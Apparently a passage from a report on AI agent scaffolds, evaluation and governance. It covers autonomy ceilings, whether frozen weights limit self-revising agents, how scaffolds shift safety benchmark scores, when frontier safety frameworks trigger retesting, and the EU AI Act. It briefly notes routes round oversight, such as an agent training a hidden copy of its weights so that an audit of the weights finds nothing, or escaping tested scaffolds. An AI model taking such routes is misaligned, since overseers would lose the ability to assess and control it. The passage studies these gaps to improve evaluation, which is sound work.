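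Alternatively, the deployer can set only an upper limit and let the model choose how to act within it. Claude Code's ultracode setting works this way, letting Claude plan workflows. Codex CLI gives the model tools to start, message, resume and close subagents, which *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) describes as full control over delegation. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) proposes a similar but untested structure for sharing data, in which the owner declares a ceiling on what subagents may do with the data and the agent sets narrower permissions beneath it.

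One way to decide between these views is to check whether autonomy can vary while access stays fixed. Suppose a deployer gives two agents the same tools, files and permission rules. One stops after each stage to ask the user whether its approach is right, while the other starts 40 subagents and returns with a finished report. The second acts more autonomously because the user is much less involved. The upper-limit view therefore describes most current set-ups better.

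The deployer can narrow the range of autonomy by enforcing specific stops. If the runtime requires a person's approval before every action, no agent can act alone, and the deployer has set the level. But with 40 subagents, this takes the user hours and leads to careless approvals, so deployers have a strong reason to allow more autonomy. They can leave reversible work to the model and reserve enforced stops for actions such as spending money or sending data externally.

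How much an upper limit restricts the model also depends on what the user chooses. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypassPermissions mode. If a user does this outside a sandbox and has set no other rules, the model can do roughly whatever the user's own account on that computer can do.

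## What tests of a frozen model show when its scaffold can change

When a deployer grants broad access, what an agent can do with it depends on the model and on whatever scaffold the model builds. Developers estimate this by testing the model before release, in scaffolds they have chosen. The results may not apply a few weeks later, even though the weights haven't changed, because the model may be running in a scaffold that nobody has tested.

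Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, examine how much frozen weights guarantee about an agent that keeps revising its own work. (A checkpoint is a saved set of weights.) They write the system as

S = (W, C)

where W stands for the frozen weights and C for the changeable scaffold, the same split as θ and Σ earlier. They conclude that frozen weights may limit where the agent ends up, but don't make its progress towards that limit steady.

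### Why gains shrink under a fixed ceiling

Suppose an agent revises a piece of code in rounds. V(z₀) is the quality of its first draft on a scale from 0 to 1, and ηₜ (eta) is the average improvement in round t. If no draft the agent can reach scores above a ceiling B, all the improvements together have to fit between the first draft and the ceiling:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V(z₀)

An agent that starts at 0.4 and has a ceiling of 0.7 can gain at most 0.3. If it improved by 0.05 per round, it would reach the ceiling in six rounds. Its gains must eventually shrink towards zero, however it works.

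The most a frozen model can do depends on its scaffold. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of an agent stuck on a test that passes or fails unpredictably, so the agent can't tell whether a fix has worked. The agent writes a small script that isolates the test. The script stays available in later rounds, so the agent can now confirm fixes it couldn't check before, even though its weights haven't changed.

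In the invented run below, each round closes half of the gap to the ceiling. Before round 4, the agent writes a tool like this, and the ceiling rises from 0.7 to 0.8.

| Round | Ceiling | Score after the round | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.550 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.625 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.663 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.731 | 0.069 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.766 | 0.034 |

The agent passes 0.7 in round 4, although its shrinking gains through round 3 suggested that it never would. The gain in round 4 is nearly twice the gain in round 3. If no scaffold could lift this model above 0.9, its total improvement would still be at most 0.5, however many tools it wrote. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call this limit on the score V*(W).

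The inequality doesn't determine when the gains come. The agent could stay at 0.66 for a hundred rounds and then jump by 0.1, so a flat stretch is weak evidence that it has reached its limit. Knowing that a limit exists also gives little reassurance without knowing its value, which Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues haven't measured for any model. An agent might become dangerous well below 0.9.

The proof also requires a score with a maximum. On a test marked out of 100, gains have to shrink near the top even if the agent's ability keeps growing. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't apply to open-ended measures, such as how many transactions a program handles per second.

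### Whether the weights set a limit

The argument assumes that a rewritten scaffold can extend what the agent can reach while the weights stay fixed, and that V*(W) limits every scaffold the model can construct. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues checked the algebra with Lean, the language L3M is written in, but that check can't establish whether the assumptions hold for real agents.

There is decent evidence for the first assumption. The frozen model in Xu's study did far better on search tasks once its scaffold could handle long results. Retrying in the old scaffold would probably not have achieved this, since long results would have kept breaking the runs. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also cite a study by Xue and Yang (2026), in which a model designed its own improvement process while it ran. This process did better than ones designed by people when the model was strong, but worse when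 it was medium. That would make sense if the weights determine how much a model gains from the freedom to change its scaffold.

One objection is that a model able to write the isolation script could already, in a sense, reach everything the script led to, so the reachable set never grew and the agent only took more steps to explore it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues admit they have no sharp test for separating ordinary reasoning from an action that extends the agent's reach. The difference may not matter much to an evaluator, because a test that ends before the agent writes the script will underestimate the agent either way.

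The second assumption is harder to defend. Suppose a model can score at most 0.9 by itself, but its scaffold can send hard cases to a stronger model that scores 0.97. The agent can reach 0.97 by passing on the stronger model's answer. Counting such answers towards V*(W) would save the assumption, but V*(W) would then depend on which model services the agent can reach and pay for, so it would no longer be a property of the weights.

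Training runs cause a similar problem. In SEAL (Zweiger and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the data for its own further training, though it gets worse at earlier tasks as the updates accumulate. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that a scaffold with permission to change the weights escapes the limit, because the weights are no longer frozen. An auditor who compared the weights before and after would notice the change, but would find nothing if the agent instead trained a copy of its weights and called that copy from its scaffold.

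V*(W) also covers only scaffolds that the model can build itself. In the household simulation, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a program to replace a small model, and the small model's limit did not apply to that program. An agent that can download software can also use scaffolds it could never have written.

Frozen weights therefore limit an agent's ability only if the agent can't call a stronger model, train one, or use outside code. This limit depends partly on the deployment, because a deployer can prevent all three by restricting the agent's network access, credentials and computing budget. These restrictions are also among the controls that hold up best when an agent rewrites its scaffold.

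### Picking the best of several agents

An agent that can start subagents might give the same task to several of them and keep the best answer. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that this doesn't raise the ceiling. If worker i runs in scaffold Cᵢ and can reach at most V*(W, Cᵢ), then the best that selection can reach is

V*_best = maxᵢ V*(W, Cᵢ)

Selection returns one worker's answer unchanged, so the result can't be better than the best answer any worker could give. If three workers have ceilings of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, the group's ceiling is 0.80. The group may reach that ceiling sooner if every worker is consulted in each round and the best draft goes forward. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had expected that selection could sometimes beat the best worker, until the proof check produced a counterexample.

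The ceiling in this result is the highest quality that any worker can reach on any task, so selection can still raise the average across tasks above that of the best worker. Suppose worker A can score 0.8 on one task and 0.2 on another, and worker B the reverse. Each averages 0.5. Picking the better answer to each task raises the average to 0.8, although the highest score on any task is still 0.8. Most benchmarks report averages, so selection can beat every individual worker on them if the workers succeed on different tasks and something reliable, such as a test suite, identifies the better answer.

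Without a reliable check, the agent could let its workers vote. A majority vote is right on every task only if fewer than half of the workers fail each one. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested this with 30 workers on 55 coding tasks. All 30 workers failed on at least one task, and at least half failed on each of 23 tasks, so the vote was wrong on 42% of the 55 tasks. The workers came from only two Claude models with three kinds of feedback, so the result may not carry over to models from different developers. Still, it is a reason to doubt an agent that starts 30 copies of itself and treats their agreement as confirmation.

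Neither result covers subagents that each do part of a job. If 40 subagents read one file each and another combines their reports, the final answer may be better than any of the 40 could have produced.

### Gains per round in coding agents

The 30 workers come from an experiment with real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a public coding benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet each had four rounds per task in a fixed scaffold. After every round, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran the repository's tests and recorded any improvement in the best score so far. Haiku's average gains in rounds two, three and four were 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033, and Sonnet's were 0.156, 0.068 and 0.029.

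These numbers have the predicted shape, but there are two other explanations. The average includes tasks the agent had already solved, which can't improve further, and the remaining tasks are harder. The loop also stopped as soon as a task passed, so nobody knows what further rounds would have done to those drafts. Because the scaffold never changed, the experiment can't test whether a new tool would have restarted the gains.

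Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also studied 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. Each commit (a saved set of changes) changed about 0.77 times as many lines as the one before. Commits also shrank in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools, where the ratio was 0.86. People make their big changes first and polish afterwards, whether or not they have reached a limit. So the sessions aren't evidence that frozen weights cause the levelling-off, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues don't claim they are.

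They propose an experiment that would come closer to an answer, but they haven't run it. It would keep one model fixed and move it through four scaffolds:

| Stage | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| S0 | Write code without tools |
| S1 | Also run tests |
| S2 | Also search or retrieve code |
| S3 | Also write new tools during a run and keep them for later rounds |

Every task would run in every round, even after the agent had solved it. The researchers would record the gain per round and the coverage, the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in k attempts. If the hypothesis is right, coverage should level off in each of the first three stages, at a higher level whenever a stage adds new reach. That level could rise during a run only in S3. If coverage were the same in all four stages, these scaffolds would not extend the agent's reach, and testing the weights alone would be enough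 for those tasks.

Coverage is an imperfect measure of reach. Suppose a tool raises the chance of solving a task from 0.1% to 10% per attempt. With ten attempts, coverage of such tasks would rise from about 1% to about 65%, which looks like new reach even though the agent could already have solved them by luck. The stages would also need equal computing budgets, for the reason Wang and colleagues gave when they criticized scaffold revision. Even so, the experiment would be more informative than the existing data because it would vary only the scaffold.

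### Safety scores in four configurations

A new scaffold can change how safely a model responds, as well as make an agent more capable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), first released in March and revised in October, analyses 60,112 of the 62,808 responses collected from six models. The benchmarks tested for social bias, false beliefs, wrongly calibrated refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds.

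| Configuration | How it works | Safe answers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | One call to the model | 75.9% | – |
| ReAct | The model reasons and can use simple tools in a loop | 75.1% | −0.8 |
| Multi-agent | A second call criticises the answer, and the model may revise it | 75.0% | −0.8 |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question, separate workers answer the parts, and a last call combines them | 68.6% | −7.3 |

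Much of the fall under map-reduce seems to come from the question format. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and when the model split them up, the workers usually didn't get the answer options. In a sample of recorded calls, option markers appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step but in only 8 of 423 inputs to the workers. Gringras then added the options to every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions about bias and false beliefs with five of the models.

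| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The middle columns give the number of safe answers out of 200. The five models together lost 173 safe answers under map-reduce and regained 103 of them, about 60%, when the options were restored. Gringras's earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, attributed the scaffold finding to format. The October version of the paper is more careful because restoring the options also changed the workers' instructions, so the experiment can't cleanly divide the loss between format and reasoning.

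Information can also be lost this way outside multiple-choice tests. For example, a Claude Code subagent can miss a user's restriction.

The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the overall score by only 0.4 points, but the share of answers in which Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, and Llama 4's share rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

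In a further test, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only the instructions for reviewing an answer. Neutral instructions moved scores on the bias benchmark by less than 4 points. Instructions to search aggressively for bias lowered all six models' scores, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. The models more often answered wrongly that a passage didn't contain enough information. A similarly strict review for misconceptions raised every model's score on the questions about false beliefs.

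Models can add their own review step when they write a scaffold, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Gringras's evidence suggests that the wording of the step can matter more than its presence, so an evaluator can't predict its effect from a diagram of the scaffold.

The study used questions rather than actions, and none of its scaffolds changed during a run. Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, but the fall under map-reduce is still 5.6 points when Opus is excluded. The results don't establish how a scaffold would affect an agent's tendency to break into computers or copy itself, but they show that a model's safety score in one scaffold may not hold in another, even when the weights and questions are the same.

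### What triggers a new assessment

Several AI companies publish frameworks describing which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they respond when a model reaches them. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, these companies already use good scaffolds in their tests. The weakness is in when they test, because most events that prompt a new assessment happen during training.

In the run that rose from 0.4 to 0.766, the agent scored 0.663 after round 3. Suppose the developer considers a score of 0.75 dangerous and tests the agent at that point. The developer adds a safety margin of 0.08 for later improvements, gets 0.743, and releases the model. After two more rounds with the new tool, the agent scores 0.766. The model has had no further training, so a rule that requires new tests only after training would not require one here.

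In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training that also counts more efficient methods) and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues report that the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) instead ties assessment to the end of a post-training run, the later phase of training that shapes a model's behaviour. On its web page *The Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind also promises to detect dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle". That could include the months after release, when scaffolds change, but it is a general aim and doesn't specifically require new tests when a scaffold changes.

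Anthropic's current rule is less clear. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite the July 2026 version of its policy for two testing triggers, a fourfold increase in effective compute and six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements". If those enhancements include better scaffolds, scaffold changes would count after a delay, though no single change would prompt a test. But this rule may come from an older version of the policy, because *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of an earlier version, describes nearly the same rule. The February rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organised around Risk Reports and has a separate section on their scope and timing. Anthropic amended the policy again in April.

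OpenAI comes closest to a trigger based on the scaffold. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, as quoted by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, covers any agentic system that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", including important agents that OpenAI uses only internally. A new scaffold around an old model could qualify, but someone at OpenAI has to judge the increase substantial, which is difficult before testing it. The framework also describes any single round of capability testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds keep improving.

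On this evidence, none of the three companies automatically runs a new assessment when a scaffold changes. A full assessment after every change would be as impractical as a new autonomy certificate for every version. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest monitoring whether an agent is extending its own scaffold, for instance by writing tools it keeps. Many new tools add little, so this would cause false alarms. A developer could reduce these by running each new version on a small, fixed set of tasks and ordering a full assessment only if the score rises sharply.

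Evaluators would also need better records. The AI Security Institute's Inspect framework precisely records the scaffold at the start of a test, and its standard agent can write and run programs. But according to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, the basic description of a test doesn't show whether the agent expanded what it could do during the run. Without that record, two agents with the same weights and starting scaffold could finish with quite different tools and still appear in the results as one system.

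### Model and system in the EU AI Act

Developers can monitor the scaffolds they run, but they may never see the ones that agents build on a customer's computers. The EU AI Act (2024) regulates models and systems separately. It treats a general-purpose model as a component that becomes part of an AI system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce large-scale risks. The duties for systems depend mainly on how they are used.

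Under this division, a scaffold belongs to the system, whoever wrote it. But the Act's criteria for deciding which models pose a systemic risk include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access, which people usually think of as features of a deployment.

The Act gives duties to people and organisations, so a model can't be legally responsible for a scaffold it writes. If a company sells an agent that revises its own scaffold, the company is its provider, and the revisions are most naturally part of the company's product. If a business gives a model a shell and lets it build an agent for the business's own use, the business is probably both provider and deployer, because the Act counts as a provider anyone who has a system developed and puts it into service under their own name.

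Responsibility is less clear when an agent rewrites a high-risk system supplied by someone else. Under the Act, whoever substantially modifies such a system takes on the provider's duties. A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A provider can foresee that an agent will rewrite its scaffold, but often can't foresee what it will write. The Act also doesn't settle whether a deployer modifies the system merely by leaving the agent able to rewrite its scaffold.
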